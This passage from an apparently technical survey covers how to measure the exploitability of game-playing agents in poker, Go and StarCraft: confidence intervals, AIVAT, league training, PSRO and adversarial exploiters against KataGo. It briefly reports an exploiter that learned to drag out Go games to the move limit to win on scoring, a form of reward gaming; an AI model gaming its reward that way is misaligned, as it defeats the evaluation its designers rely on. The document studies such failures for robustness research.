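Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i games the exploiter wins. The upper end is the rate at which k or fewer wins would be equally unlikely. The interval contains the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, whatever that rate is.

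The cyclic-adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7 percent) against the defended KataGo with 4,096 visits, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of 94.3 to 96.9 percent. If the exploiter played each colour equally often, the formula 2p − 1 gives a bound of 0.89 at the lower end of the interval, compared with 0.91 from the raw win rate. The correction is small because there were so many games.

A common shortcut is p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives nearly the same interval here. It breaks down when the exploiter wins every game or none, because the estimated error is then zero. Suppose an exploiter wins 0 of 50 games. If its true win rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which equals 0.05 when

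p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The one-sided 95 percent upper limit on the exploiter's win rate is 5.8 percent, so it might still win about one game in 17. The exploiter would have to lose 299 games in a row to lower the limit to 1 percent.

Wang and colleagues report that their original exploiter won 0 of 50 games against a version of KataGo trained on cyclic positions when KataGo used 32 visits per move, and 119 of 2,050 (5.8 percent) when it used 11. An exploiter with a 5.8 percent win rate would have about a 5 percent chance of winning none of 50 games, so the 50 games are barely enough to rule out that the extra search made no difference.

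### How many poker hands a test needs

Poker results vary much more than wins and losses. For an interval that extends a distance h on either side of the average, the number of hands is

n = (1.96 · σ / h)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the result of one hand. If σ is 20 big blinds and h is 50 mbb/h, or 0.05 big blinds, then

n = (1.96 · 20 / 0.05)² = 784² ≈ 615,000 hands

Halving h takes four times as many hands. In Go, with payoffs of 1 and −1, σ is at most 1, so about 1,000 games are enough to measure a win rate to within 3 percentage points.

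The σ of 20 big blinds is an assumption, and the actual value depends on the players and on how many chips they can bet. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) measured a σ of 26 chips, or 13 big blinds, using a million no-limit hands in which each player started with 100 big blinds. With that value, the test needs about 259,000 hands. Competition programs usually start with 200 big blinds, so larger swings are possible.

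Steinberger and colleagues played a million hands between DREAM and its trained exploiter and report a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 mbb per game. If 5 mbb is the half-width of the interval, the standard deviation was about 2.6 big blinds per game. Bets in Flop Hold'em have a fixed size, which keeps the swings small. With a standard deviation of 20 big blinds, a million hands would have given a half-width of 39 mbb per game.

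### Control variates and repeated deals

Much of the variation in poker comes from the cards, and the researcher knows exactly how likely each deal was. The method of control variates uses this knowledge. Let v be the result of a hand, and let w be some other quantity whose true average ω is known, such as a score for how good the exploiter's starting cards are. The corrected result is

v − c · (w − ω)

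The correction lowers the exploiter's result if its cards were better than average and raises it if they were worse. Since w − ω averages zero, the corrected result has the same expected value as v for any constant c fixed in advance. Choosing c = Cov(v, w)/Var(w) minimizes the variance, leaving (1 − ρ²) · Var(v), where ρ is the correlation between v and w. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 36 percent of Var(v), so the test needs only 36 percent as many hands for the same precision.

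Duplicate poker gets a similar benefit without any scoring formula. The two programs play a set of hands, then swap seats and play the same cards again, so each gets the good cards once. If the correlation between the exploiter's results in the two hands of a pair is r, the variance of the pair's average is

σ² · (1 + r)/2

If the two hands were unrelated, their average result would have variance σ²/2. Because the exploiter holds the stronger cards in one hand and the weaker cards in the other, r is normally negative, and at r = −0.5 the test needs half as many hands as it would with unrelated ones. The researcher has to treat each pair as one observation when computing the standard error. Frozen programs suit this method because neither carries information from the first hand into the second.

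Repeated deals also help in comparing two exploiters, or an exploiter with a copy of the frozen agent. If both candidates play the same cards against the same opponent, luck with the cards affects both results and partly cancels in the difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

This is the method of common random numbers. *StratFormer* uses it to measure how much more its poker agent wins than an equilibrium policy would on identical deals. For each opponent, it plays three trials of 3,000 hands and computes a 95 percent interval as 1.96 standard errors around the mean of the three trial averages. The correct multiplier is 4.30, because three values give a poor estimate of the standard error. With this correction, a reported gain of 0.084 ± 0.045 big blinds per hand becomes 0.084 ± 0.099, an interval that includes zero.

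### AIVAT

Giving both sides the same cards does not remove the luck in the players' own random choices. An agent that bluffs 40 percent of the time may happen to bluff at the worst moment. AIVAT, the "action-informed value assessment tool" of Burch and colleagues, corrects for this luck too. It builds on MIVAT, an older method that corrects only for chance events such as the deal.

Both methods need a value function u, which estimates how much a player will win after each possible event. When the event happens, they add a correction:

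estimated value before the event − estimated value after it

or, in symbols,

Σ over a of p(a) · u(a) − u(a₀)

Here p(a) is the probability of outcome a, and a₀ is the outcome that occurred. In Kuhn poker, suppose the exploiter is equally likely to receive a jack, a queen or a king, and u is −1, 0 and 1 for these cards, respectively. The average of u is 0, so the correction is −1 after a king and +1 after a jack.

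The estimates can be badly wrong without biasing the result. If u valued the jack at −2, the queen at 0 and the king at 5, the average would be 1 and the corrections would be 3, 1 and −4, which still average zero. The correction averages zero for any u because the outcome is drawn with the same probabilities p that the formula uses. Poor estimates make the method less effective, and very poor ones can add variance.

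AIVAT applies the same correction to the decisions of any player whose policy is known. Suppose the agent bets with probability 0.4, and u gives the exploiter 0.5 after a bet and −0.5 after a check. The value before the decision is 0.4 · 0.5 − 0.6 · 0.5 = −0.1. The correction is then −0.6 if the agent bets and 0.4 if it checks, and

0.4 · (−0.6) + 0.6 · 0.4 = 0

The last ingredient is imaginary observations. When a hand is over, AIVAT also considers the other cards that the known player could have held while playing the same way in public. It replaces the actual result with the average

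Σ over z of π(z) · v(z) / Σ over z of π(z)

where z runs over these possible versions of the hand, v(z) is the exploiter's result and π(z) is the probability that chance and the known player contribute to z. The other player sees the same thing in every version, so their probabilities cancel and their policy can remain unknown.

For example, suppose the agent bets every king and 40 percent of its jacks, and the exploiter calls with a queen. The exploiter loses 2 chips to the king and wins 2 from the jack. AIVAT records

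(1 · (−2) + 0.4 · 2)/1.4 ≈ −0.86

whichever card the agent really had. Each correction at an earlier decision averages over possible cards in the same way.

AIVAT requires the complete policy of at least one player to improve on MIVAT, including how that player would have acted with other cards. It also requires the other player's private cards once the hand is over. A researcher who tests an exploiter usually has all of this information, and may know both policies. But if the known player searches before every move, computing its action probabilities for every possible set of private cards may take longer than playing more hands.

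The probabilities also have to be right. If the agent in the example really bets half the time, the correction averages 0.5 · (−0.6) + 0.5 · 0.4 = −0.1 instead of zero, which biases the result. Planning moves with a bad imitation of the agent only lowers the exploiter's winnings, but using that imitation in AIVAT can make the winnings look larger than they are. When the probabilities are uncertain, it is safe to leave the correction out.

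### How much AIVAT saves

Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT in no-limit hold'em, on a million hands in which a weak approximation of an equilibrium policy played against itself. The value function came from a very small, simplified version of the game. The last column applies the sample-size formula to their standard deviations:

| Method | Standard deviation (big blinds per hand) | Hands for ±50 mbb/h |
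|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 13.0 | 259,000 |
| MIVAT | 10.6 | 174,000 |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 8.0 | 99,000 |
| AIVAT, one policy known | 4.0 | 25,000 |

AIVAT cut the standard deviation by about 68 percent, so it needs roughly a tenth as many hands for the same precision. It did about as well when one side was much stronger. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that it worked even better in evaluating DeepStack, a poker program whose matches against professionals were expensive to run.

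AIVAT reduces variance more when its value function fits the players better. In Leduc hold'em, Burch and colleagues used values from an equilibrium policy playing itself. When both players in the test used that policy, AIVAT removed more than 99 percent of the standard deviation. When one player instead called or raised at random, AIVAT removed between 48 and 75 percent. It did slightly worse using both players' policies than using only the equilibrium player's, because the value function misjudged the random player's decisions. Exploiters also tend to play unlike anything in the agent's self-play, so a value function trained on games between the exploiter and the agent should fit better.

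Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, show that a badly fitted value function can be worse than none. They reanalysed 10,000 hands played by Pluribus, a six-player poker program. Without access to its policy, they could correct only for luck in the cards, and one of their learned value functions raised the standard error from 88 to 99 mbb/h. Pluribus's developers, who knew its policy, had obtained a standard error of 25 mbb/h with AIVAT. Pluribus lost 70 mbb/h by the chip count, but AIVAT estimated a win of 48 mbb/h. The one-sided lower confidence bound is about 7 mbb/h with AIVAT and −215 mbb/h with the chip count.

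Kim and Sandholm also showed that the method can be misused. The proof that corrections average to zero assumes that the value function does not depend on the hands it corrects. When they fitted the value function to the test hands to minimise the variance, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/h, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. They could also tune it to make any chosen player appear to have won, or to have lost, with overwhelming statistical significance. They conclude that researchers should finalise the value function before they see the test data.

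Their improvement gives less weight to hands for which the value function is uncertain. This lowered their standard error from 99 to 75 mbb/h, and they report needing 43 percent fewer hands as a result. It needs about 27 percent fewer hands than simply counting chips. The weighted average can be biased if the weights are correlated with the results, so it is less suitable for a lower bound than plain AIVAT.

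### Choosing the best exploiter

Suppose a researcher saves 20 versions of an exploiter, tests each in 50 games and reports the best, and every version truly wins 50 percent of its games. The standard deviation of each measured win rate is

√(0.5 · 0.5/50) ≈ 7.1 percentage points

The highest of 20 normally distributed values lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the highest-scoring version will win about 63 percent of its games. The formula 2p − 1 then gives 0.26 when the correct value is 0.

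An ordinary confidence interval does not fix this, because it is valid only if the researcher chose the version before seeing the results. With 50 games, 32 wins are enough to put the lower end of a one-sided interval above one half. A version with a true win rate of one half wins at least 32 games 3.2 percent of the time, but among 20 such versions, at least one does so 48 percent of the time.

The simplest remedy is to use the short tests only to choose a version, then estimate its win rate from fresh games alone. The alternative is to use a wider confidence interval for every version. With 20 versions, each interval would need a 0.25 percent chance of error instead of 5 percent, and a version would have to win 36 of its 50 games to show that its true win rate is above one half. Playing fresh games is usually a better use of computing time.

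Wang and colleagues tested saved versions of the cyclic-adversary in 50 games each and reported results for the strongest from about 1,000 games. With that many games, choosing the strongest version could inflate the reported win rate only slightly. Even if the 1,052 games included the 50 used for selection, and the exploiter had won all 50, its win rate in the remaining games would be 95.5 percent, compared with the reported 95.7.

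The same problem arises when choosing among training runs, learning methods or versions of local best response. The highest measured average is biased upwards unless it is recomputed from games that were not used to make the choice.

### Looking at the results during the test

Checking the results as they come in and stopping once the interval excludes zero also makes a false result more likely, because each look is another chance for luck to produce one. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, simulated 2,000 poker tests with a true average of zero. They computed an ordinary 95 percent interval after every hand from the 30th to the 5,000th, and stopped when it excluded zero. This happened in 61 percent of the tests, typically after about 59 hands.

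If the researcher plans only a few looks, it is enough to make each one stricter. Five looks with 99 percent intervals have at most a 5 percent chance of any error. For continuous monitoring there are confidence sequences, which are intervals that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability:

Pr(the true average lies in the interval after every number of hands) ≥ 0.95

The researcher can then stop at any time, for any reason, and report the current interval.

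Li, Chen and Huang combine confidence sequences with AIVAT. The value function can keep learning during the test, as long as the version used to correct each hand has learned only from earlier hands. This restriction avoids the misuse that Kim and Sandholm describe. In simulated Leduc hands where the initial value function was based on the wrong opponent, learning cut the hands needed for a precision of ±0.1 chips from 3,078 to 2,280. With a perfect value function, 1,786 hands would have been enough.

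They also compared two kinds of confidence sequence on 71,439 no-limit hands played by 15 language-model agents. AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. With an approximate sequence, whose guarantee holds only in the limit of many hands, chip counts needed 74 times as many hands as AIVAT to reach ±1 big blind. With a sequence designed to be exact for any number of hands, they needed only 1.37 times as many.

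The exact sequence gains so little because it has to allow for rare, very large results that have not happened yet. Suppose an exploiter wins 0.01 big blinds in nearly every hand but loses 200 once in 10,000. It loses money on average, yet it has an 82 percent chance of getting through 2,000 hands without the big loss, and until then it seems to win steadily with no variance at all. An exact method must therefore know the largest possible result, B. For the sequence that Li, Chen and Huang use, the half-width after t hands is at least

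4 · B · ln(2/0.05)/t

With B at 200 big blinds, reaching ±1 big blind takes at least 2,951 hands, however low the variance is, and reaching ±50 mbb/h takes at least 59,000. AIVAT can raise this minimum because its corrections widen the range of possible results. In Leduc, a hand is worth at most 13 chips before correction, and the proven limit after correction is 117. Nobody has proved a limit on the corrected results for the no-limit game, so the factor of 1.37 was observed but is not guaranteed.

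In the simulation with a true average of zero, the approximate sequence wrongly excluded zero in 10.4 percent of tests. That is far better than 61 percent but still about twice the intended rate, so a researcher who wants a firm lower bound should calibrate the sequence first or fix the number of hands in advance. The exact version is more practical in Go, where B is 1 and the formula requires only 148 games for a half-width of 0.1. An ordinary interval needs 384 games when the players are evenly matched.

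Confidence sequences can also guide an exploiter while it plays. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes an agent that starts with an equilibrium policy and tracks how often its opponent folds, calls and raises in different situations. It treats a habit as real only when the confidence sequence clearly excludes the equilibrium frequency. Because it tracks 30 frequencies at once, it allows each a thirtieth of the total 5 percent chance of error. It then computes a cautious response to the confirmed habits.

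Before using this response, the agent calculates its exact exploitability and rejects it if the figure exceeds a set budget. This figure is the certificate in the title. It bounds how much the agent can lose on average if the opponent tries to exploit it in turn, even if the agent has misread the opponent. It is not a lower bound on the agent's winnings, and calculating it is feasible only in small games such as Leduc.

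Small weaknesses take many observations to confirm. Li and Huang estimate that it takes about 1,000 to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28 percent of the time rather than the equilibrium 10 percent. In Leduc, they tested the agent against 12 opponents whose play was slightly off in many situations. The agent had enough evidence to start exploiting one of them within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

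## Exploiters inside league training

Once an exploiter has found a weakness, the natural next step is to unfreeze the agent and train it against that exploiter. Gleave and colleagues tried this in their simulated robot contests. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) reports that the retrained agent could handle the exploiter it had practised against, but a newly trained exploiter beat it again. It also became worse against ordinary opponents. KataGo had the same trouble after training on cyclic positions. League training makes the process continuous, with exploiters attacking the agent while it learns and the agent training against frozen copies of all of them.

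### AlphaStar's league

The best-known league produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which each player commands one of three races. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe training twelve networks at once: a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. They first trained every network to imitate human players, then regularly added frozen copies of each one to the league, which held almost 900 copies after 44 days. Nine of the twelve networks existed only to strengthen the three main agents, which were the only ones meant for use.

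| Network | Opponents | When it adds a frozen copy | When it returns to its starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen copies, 15% past main exploiters and old copies it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, plus frozen copies of them if it rarely wins | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
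| League exploiter | All frozen copies | On beating the whole league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a quarter of its copies |

Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat, even if an agent outside it could beat them easily. Resetting an exploiter makes it search again from human-like play, so it is less likely to keep refining one strategy.

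A network does not choose among frozen copies evenly. The probability that network A plays frozen copy B is

f(x_B) / Σ over C of f(x_C)

where x_B is the fraction of games A wins against B, and C runs over all the candidates. The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the opponents that A finds hardest. Suppose A beats three copies in 90, 50 and 10 percent of games. With p = 2 the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so A plays the hardest copy 76 percent of the time. If A chose evenly among 900 copies, it would meet any one exploiter in about 0.1 percent of its games and could lose all of them at almost no cost.

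Main exploiters and struggling main agents use f(x) = x(1 − x) instead, which favours evenly matched opponents and so works as a curriculum. In the example, A would then play 58 percent of its games against the copy it beats half the time.

### What the ablations measured

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a smaller setup with one map, one race and 10 billion training steps. Main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. The paper's rating formula uses base e instead of the usual base 10, so the total gain of 284 points corresponds to a predicted win rate of 67 percent rather than the 84 percent the usual formula would give.

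The researchers also compared whole leagues by having two populations each play their equilibrium mixture of members against the other. The score is the expected result, which rose from 6 to 35 to 62 percent as they added first one kind of exploiter and then the other. The paper calls this a measure of exploitability, but like Nash averaging, it can't detect a weakness that no member of either population exploits.

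Over the full training run, the main agents did better against a separate set of agents trained to follow 17 particular strategies, and the main exploiters did worse. Vinyals and colleagues took both as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust. The final agents also ranked above 99.8 percent of rated human players. But they played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games did not directly measure how exploitable the agents would be under repeated play.

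The exploiters' decline may also be due to their limited training. A main exploiter has at most 4 billion steps before it starts again from the same imitation network, while the main agents never reset. As the main agents improve, the exploiter has more to learn in the same number of steps, so it may miss weaknesses that longer training would find. *TStarBot-X* reports this problem in its own StarCraft league. Giving exploiters as many steps as AlphaStar's took more than ten days per training period. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and they fell further behind as training went on.

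### Policy-space response oracles

AlphaStar's league relies on many hand-chosen rules. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had earlier proposed a more systematic method in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They called it policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, an "oracle" being any procedure that returns a best response or an approximation to one. It works as follows:

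1. Give each player one policy, such as random play.
2. Play games between every pair of opposing policies and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to compute a mixture of policies for each player, for example an equilibrium of the small game in which players may only choose policies from the table.
4. Hold the mixtures fixed and train an exploiter against each. The opponent draws one policy from its mixture at the start of every game.
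5. Add the exploiters to the table and return to step 2.

The loop can stop when the new exploiters win no more than the current mixtures do. If the exploiters are exact best responses and the mixtures are equilibria of the small game, the loop is an older method called double oracle, which always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of these methods by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), cites a proof that the number of rounds can grow exponentially in games with hidden information.

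If both players in rock-paper-scissors start from a policy that always plays rock, the best response is paper. In the small game with rock and paper, both players always choose paper, so the next best response is scissors. Once all three moves are in the table, the mixture is the equilibrium policy of the full game, and the loop correctly stops.

Suppose training fails in the second round and returns paper instead of scissors. Paper only ties with paper, so the exploiter gains nothing and the loop stops with both players always choosing paper. That policy loses every game to scissors, so its exploitability is 1, the maximum. The stopping test uses a learned estimate of exploitability, which is too low when the exploiter's training fails.

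If the exploiters' errors had a known limit, their failure to gain would give an upper bound on exploitability. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) proves that if every response is within ε of the best, the loop ends with mixtures from which neither player can gain more than ε. Similarly, if each player's exploiter gains nothing and is within ε of a best response, NashConv is at most 2ε, but reinforcement learning in a large game doesn't provide a known ε.

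For this reason, *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) describes the result of its loop as only an "empirical equilibrium". The attacker in that study picks from a finite list of policies, so its best response is exact, but the defender's is learned. The learned response is guaranteed to be optimal only when it holds the attacker to zero, the lowest possible value. Bighashdel and colleagues use the term "resource-bounded" equilibrium to mean "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE" (Nash equilibrium).

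The choice of training opponents can also stop the loop early. In a variant called rectified PSRO, policies do not train against opponents that beat them. *Pipeline PSRO* (2020) gives a four-strategy game in which this variant stops before finding the fourth strategy, even with exact best responses.

In Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues found that exact NashConv fell faster at first with PSRO than with the older neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), but then levelled off, and NFSP ended up less exploitable. They think it matters in poker that PSRO draws one policy for a whole game, while NFSP learns a separate average for each situation. They don't blame poor exploiters for the result. PSRO's policies did win more than NFSP's against fixed, weaker opponents.

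### Why win rates inside a league mislead

League training produces exploiter win rates as a by-product. A main exploiter's average win rate does not bound the exploitability of any one version of the agent, because the agent is still learning during those games. To get a bound, a researcher has to freeze the agent and play new games against it.

The bound from a league exploiter may be far below the true exploitability because the exploiter's training ended early. AlphaStar's main exploiters reset once they win more than 70 percent of their games. A win rate of p gives a bound of 2p − 1, so 70 percent gives 0.4. If further training had raised the win rate to 95 percent, the bound would have been 0.9.

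The main agent then trains against the frozen exploiters. Beating them shows that it has learned to answer those particular opponents, but a new exploiter may find a different weakness. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) give an example in *FightLadder*, a benchmark built on arcade fighting games. At one stage of their league training, a main exploiter beat every earlier copy of the main agent it was attacking, but the current version beat every opponent on the other side of the league except that side's main agent. The league's own exploiters had therefore stopped finding weaknesses in it.

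### New exploiters against finished agents

A cleaner test freezes the finished agent and trains a new exploiter that had no part in the agent's training. Li and colleagues did this in Street Fighter II, with both players controlling the same character, Ryu. The agents saw only the screen, and every training method started from a network that had practised against the game's built-in opponent. The researchers took the highest-rated agent from each method and trained PPO exploiters against it until they stopped improving, with three random seeds. The results include the following, where left and right are the frozen agent's side of the screen:

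| How the frozen agent trained | Training steps, in millions (left / right) | Elo rating (left / right) | New exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | not given | not given | 99% / 99% |
| Independent PPO | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

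In independent PPO, the two sides learn against each other. In fictitious self-play, an agent trains against an even mixture of past versions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026), a doctoral thesis, repeats the figures from the same 2024 tests.

On the left side, the league agent's rating is 600 points above the independent PPO agent's, which implies an expected win rate of 97 percent between them. Yet new exploiters beat both agents about 95 percent of the time. The paper reports these win rates as exploitability. On the scale from −1 to 1, the exploiter's 94 percent win rate against the league agent gives a lower bound of 0.88 on that agent's exploitability.

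Li and colleagues conclude that league training and PSRO can make agents more robust, because exploiters won even more often against the starting network than against the agents trained with these methods. But independent PPO improved on the starting network by about as much, with a fourteenth of the league's training steps and no exploiters. The differences between these methods are no larger than the variation between seeds, and all the win rates were so close to 100 percent that the test could hardly have separated the methods.

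The PSRO result also calls for caution because the researchers tested only the highest-rated network, while the method's guarantees apply to the full mixture. The mixture might have done better than that network. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an equal mixture of the three moves is unexploitable even though each move is maximally exploitable on its own.

None of these agents was especially strong. On the right side, the game's built-in opponent was rated 1541, higher than any of them. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about AlphaStar, which trained for much longer and learned from human games. It does show that a league with dedicated exploiters can still produce an agent that a new exploiter beats almost every time.

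### How long a new exploiter needs

Czempin and Gleave measured how much training an exploiter needs before it starts winning. This measure can distinguish between agents even when every exploiter eventually wins. They trained each agent against n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. The opponents had no special roles like those in AlphaStar's league, and no reward for differing from one another. Training alternated between the agent and its opponents. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the agent, so the total number of training steps was n + 1 times that of the agent alone.

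One test game was Laser Tag, in which two players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam. The agents trained for 25 million steps and the new PPO exploiters for up to 50 million. Exploiters needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat agents trained by ordinary self-play. They needed almost twice as many to beat agents trained with 80 opponents, a method that took 81 times as much training as self-play.

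With longer training, the exploiters went on to beat the population-trained agents on average, while their results against the self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps. This apparent reversal doesn't make the self-play agents more robust, because they were frozen and an exploiter saved at its peak would still beat them. Czempin and Gleave attribute the decline to unstable exploiter training. Some of the self-play agents were also hard to exploit from the start.

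The other game was Simple Push, in which a defender knows which of two landmarks is the target and an aggressor must infer it from the defender's movements. Exploiters found no weakness in the original game. They succeeded after the researchers let players send each other one of 50 meaningless signals, which a perfect player would ignore. An exploiter playing the defender then earned almost twice as much against a self-play aggressor as the self-play defender did. Training the aggressor against two opponents removed most of this advantage, and 16 opponents worked no better than two. Exploiters needed at least 25 million steps to gain an edge over these agents, and the edge was still small after 50 million.

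A more favourable result for league training comes from a game that is not zero-sum. In *Learning to Contest*, Savcı (2026) trained teams of six to share a resource fairly even when some members try to take more than their share. In each round, players choose whether to claim the resource, and if several do, part of it is wasted. Savcı trained the fair players against a growing league of selfish ones, then froze the fair players and trained a new selfish player against them. The new player took 1.2 to 1.5 times its fair share on average, compared with 1.9 to 2.2 times when the fair players had trained without the league.

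The new selfish player had learned to claim mainly in the last quarter of the game, when the others had little time left to retaliate. When conflicts wasted most of the resource, a fixed script that claimed in every round took more than the trained player. Savcı therefore tested both and reported whichever result was worse for the team.

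## Using many different exploiters to find different weaknesses

A researcher may train several exploiters against one frozen agent to measure its largest loss or to list its separate weaknesses. Only the best exploiter matters for measuring the largest loss. One exploiter is rarely enough to list the weaknesses, because it usually learns only one way to win.

With exploiters e₁ to eₙ in player 2's seat, the lower bound is

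ε(π₁) ≥ max over i of u₂(π₁, eᵢ) − v₂

Exploiters that do well in different situations can be combined into a player that wins more than any of them alone. Suppose exploiters A and B each average 0.1 chips per hand in a poker game where strong and weak starting cards are equally likely. A wins 0.4 with strong cards and loses 0.2 with weak ones, while B breaks even with strong cards and wins 0.2 with weak ones. A player who follows A with strong cards and B with weak ones averages 0.3. This player chooses between A and B using only their own cards, so the result is a valid lower bound once fresh games confirm it. Without this kind of combination, adding a weaker exploiter leaves the bound unchanged, and picking an exploiter at random before each game earns only the average of their winnings.

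A list of weaknesses is more useful to a developer who wants to repair the agent. Czempin and Gleave suspect that agents retrained against one exploiter stay vulnerable because their training included too few kinds of attack.

For a fixed amount of computation, each added exploiter leaves less training for the others. The cyclic adversary that beat KataGo took 2,223 processor-days to train, so ten exploiters sharing that computation would have had about 222 each. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the original run needed 164 processor-days just to beat KataGo with one visit per move. It then made little progress for a few hundred processor-days before it abruptly found a strategy that also worked against deep search. Ten short runs would probably have missed that strategy. Dropping the weakest runs early would also have been risky, because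 this run showed little sign that it would find the strategy.

### Why separate runs repeat themselves

Separate runs tend to end at the exploit that is easiest to reach. If each run has a 90 percent chance of finding exploit A and otherwise finds exploit B, there is a 59 percent chance that five runs all find A. Training the exploiters side by side as a population doesn't prevent this. In *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) note that when some strategies are much easier to reach than others, populations often end up with strategies that look identical.

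Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, measured the repetition in Google Research Football, a simulated football game. They trained attacking teams in short scenarios and counted strategies by the route the ball took between players. Four runs that differed only in their random seeds produced an average of 2.7 strategies when three attackers faced one defender, 2.0 from corners and 1.7 from counterattacks. If there were four strategies and each run were equally likely to find any of them, four runs would find

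4 · (1 − 0.75⁴) ≈ 2.7

on average. The corner and counterattack runs therefore repeated themselves more than even chances among four strategies would explain.

### A different starting checkpoint: the gift-adversary

Changing an exploiter's starting weights can have a larger effect than changing its seed. After KataGo had trained on cyclic positions for a year, Tseng and colleagues attacked its strongest network from December 2023. To encourage exploration, they started one exploiter, the gift-adversary, from the 164-day version of the cyclic-adversary, which did not yet build rings.

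Its curriculum began with KataGo at 4 visits per move, rose one visit at a time to 8, and then doubled until it reached 512. Jumping from 4 to 8 had caused a large drop in the win rate and almost no learning. Partway through training, the exploiter began dragging out games with long sequences of captures and recaptures until they hit the move limit. The training program then scored the unfinished board, so the exploiter might have learned to stall whenever the score favoured it. Tseng and colleagues started counting such games as losses, which cut their share from 59 to 22 percent. They then made the penalty larger than for an ordinary loss, and the share fell to zero.

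After about 1,700 more processor-days of training, the gift-adversary won 91 percent of its games against KataGo with 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network is superhuman above 64 visits. The adversary's total training took 6 percent as much computation as KataGo's. If it played both colours equally often, its win rate gives a lower bound of 0.82 on exploitability at 512 visits. The attack worked less well against deeper search.

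The exploit depends on a rule called superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo plays a stone that lets the exploiter capture two, apparently for nothing in return. Normally KataGo could then capture one stone back, a pattern Go players call "sending two, returning one", but the exploiter arranges the board so that superko forbids the recapture. One of the exploiter's dead groups then comes back to life, and KataGo's position collapses. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids, and letting the exploiter capture the two stones would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule. A human player could defend by connecting the two stones instead.

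Another exploiter, which started from a network that already used cyclic attacks, found a new version of the cyclic attack against the same KataGo network. This suggests that the starting weights influenced which exploit each run found, although the two runs also had different curricula. But starting from an early version doesn't guarantee a new kind of exploit. When Tseng and colleagues trained the same 164-day version against another hardened network, it learned a cyclic attack. They also started an exploiter from the original KataGo's own weights, but its win rate against that network stayed flat for 50 million training steps.

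### Excluding strategies already found

To keep an exploiter from reusing a known exploit, a researcher can patch the agent, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, or stop rewarding the exploiter for using that exploit.

Zhou and colleagues' method, RSPO, trains policies one after another and checks each training game for novelty. For a game with states s_t and actions a_t, and an earlier policy π_j, it computes

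N_j = −Σ over t of log π_j(a_t | s_t)

N_j is small if the earlier exploiter would probably have made the same moves. Suppose the new exploiter makes 20 moves, and the earlier exploiter would have played each with probability 0.9. N_j is then about 2.1. If the earlier exploiter would instead have played three of those moves with probability 0.01, N_j rises to 15.6. With a threshold of 10, RSPO rejects the first game and accepts the second.

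The policy receives the normal reward in accepted games. In rejected games, it instead receives −log π_j(a | s) for each action, which rewards moves that the earlier policy π_j rarely makes. Zhou and colleagues report six visibly different winning strategies after six rounds on a hard StarCraft II map.

*Diversity for Contingency* (2023) uses a stricter rule. In every state, a new policy may choose only actions that are unlikely under all earlier policies. This rule might exclude too much in a board game, because two unrelated exploits can both depend on an obvious move, such as capturing a large group with one liberty left.

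Training a set of M policies together means keeping all M(M − 1)/2 pairs apart at once, or 45 pairs for ten policies. Searching for one policy at a time is simpler in theory, because each new policy has to differ only from those already found. Fu and colleagues prove that, if each search finds the best policy allowed and the measure of difference is a true distance, sequential search with a minimum distance of δ/2 earns at least as much total reward as the best joint set with a minimum distance of δ.

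Any two members of the joint set are at least δ apart, so no policy can be closer than δ/2 to both. When the i-th search begins, the i − 1 policies already found rule out at most i − 1 members. At least one of the set's i best members is therefore still allowed, and the search finds a policy at least as good. Adding up the rewards completes the proof.

Reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, but sequential search also did better in a simple experiment. Fu and colleagues trained policies to reach different landmarks on a plane. With five landmarks and five policies, the policies reached an average of 2.2 landmarks when trained together and 4.5 when trained one after another. Sequential training can take more wall-clock time because the runs can't be done in parallel.

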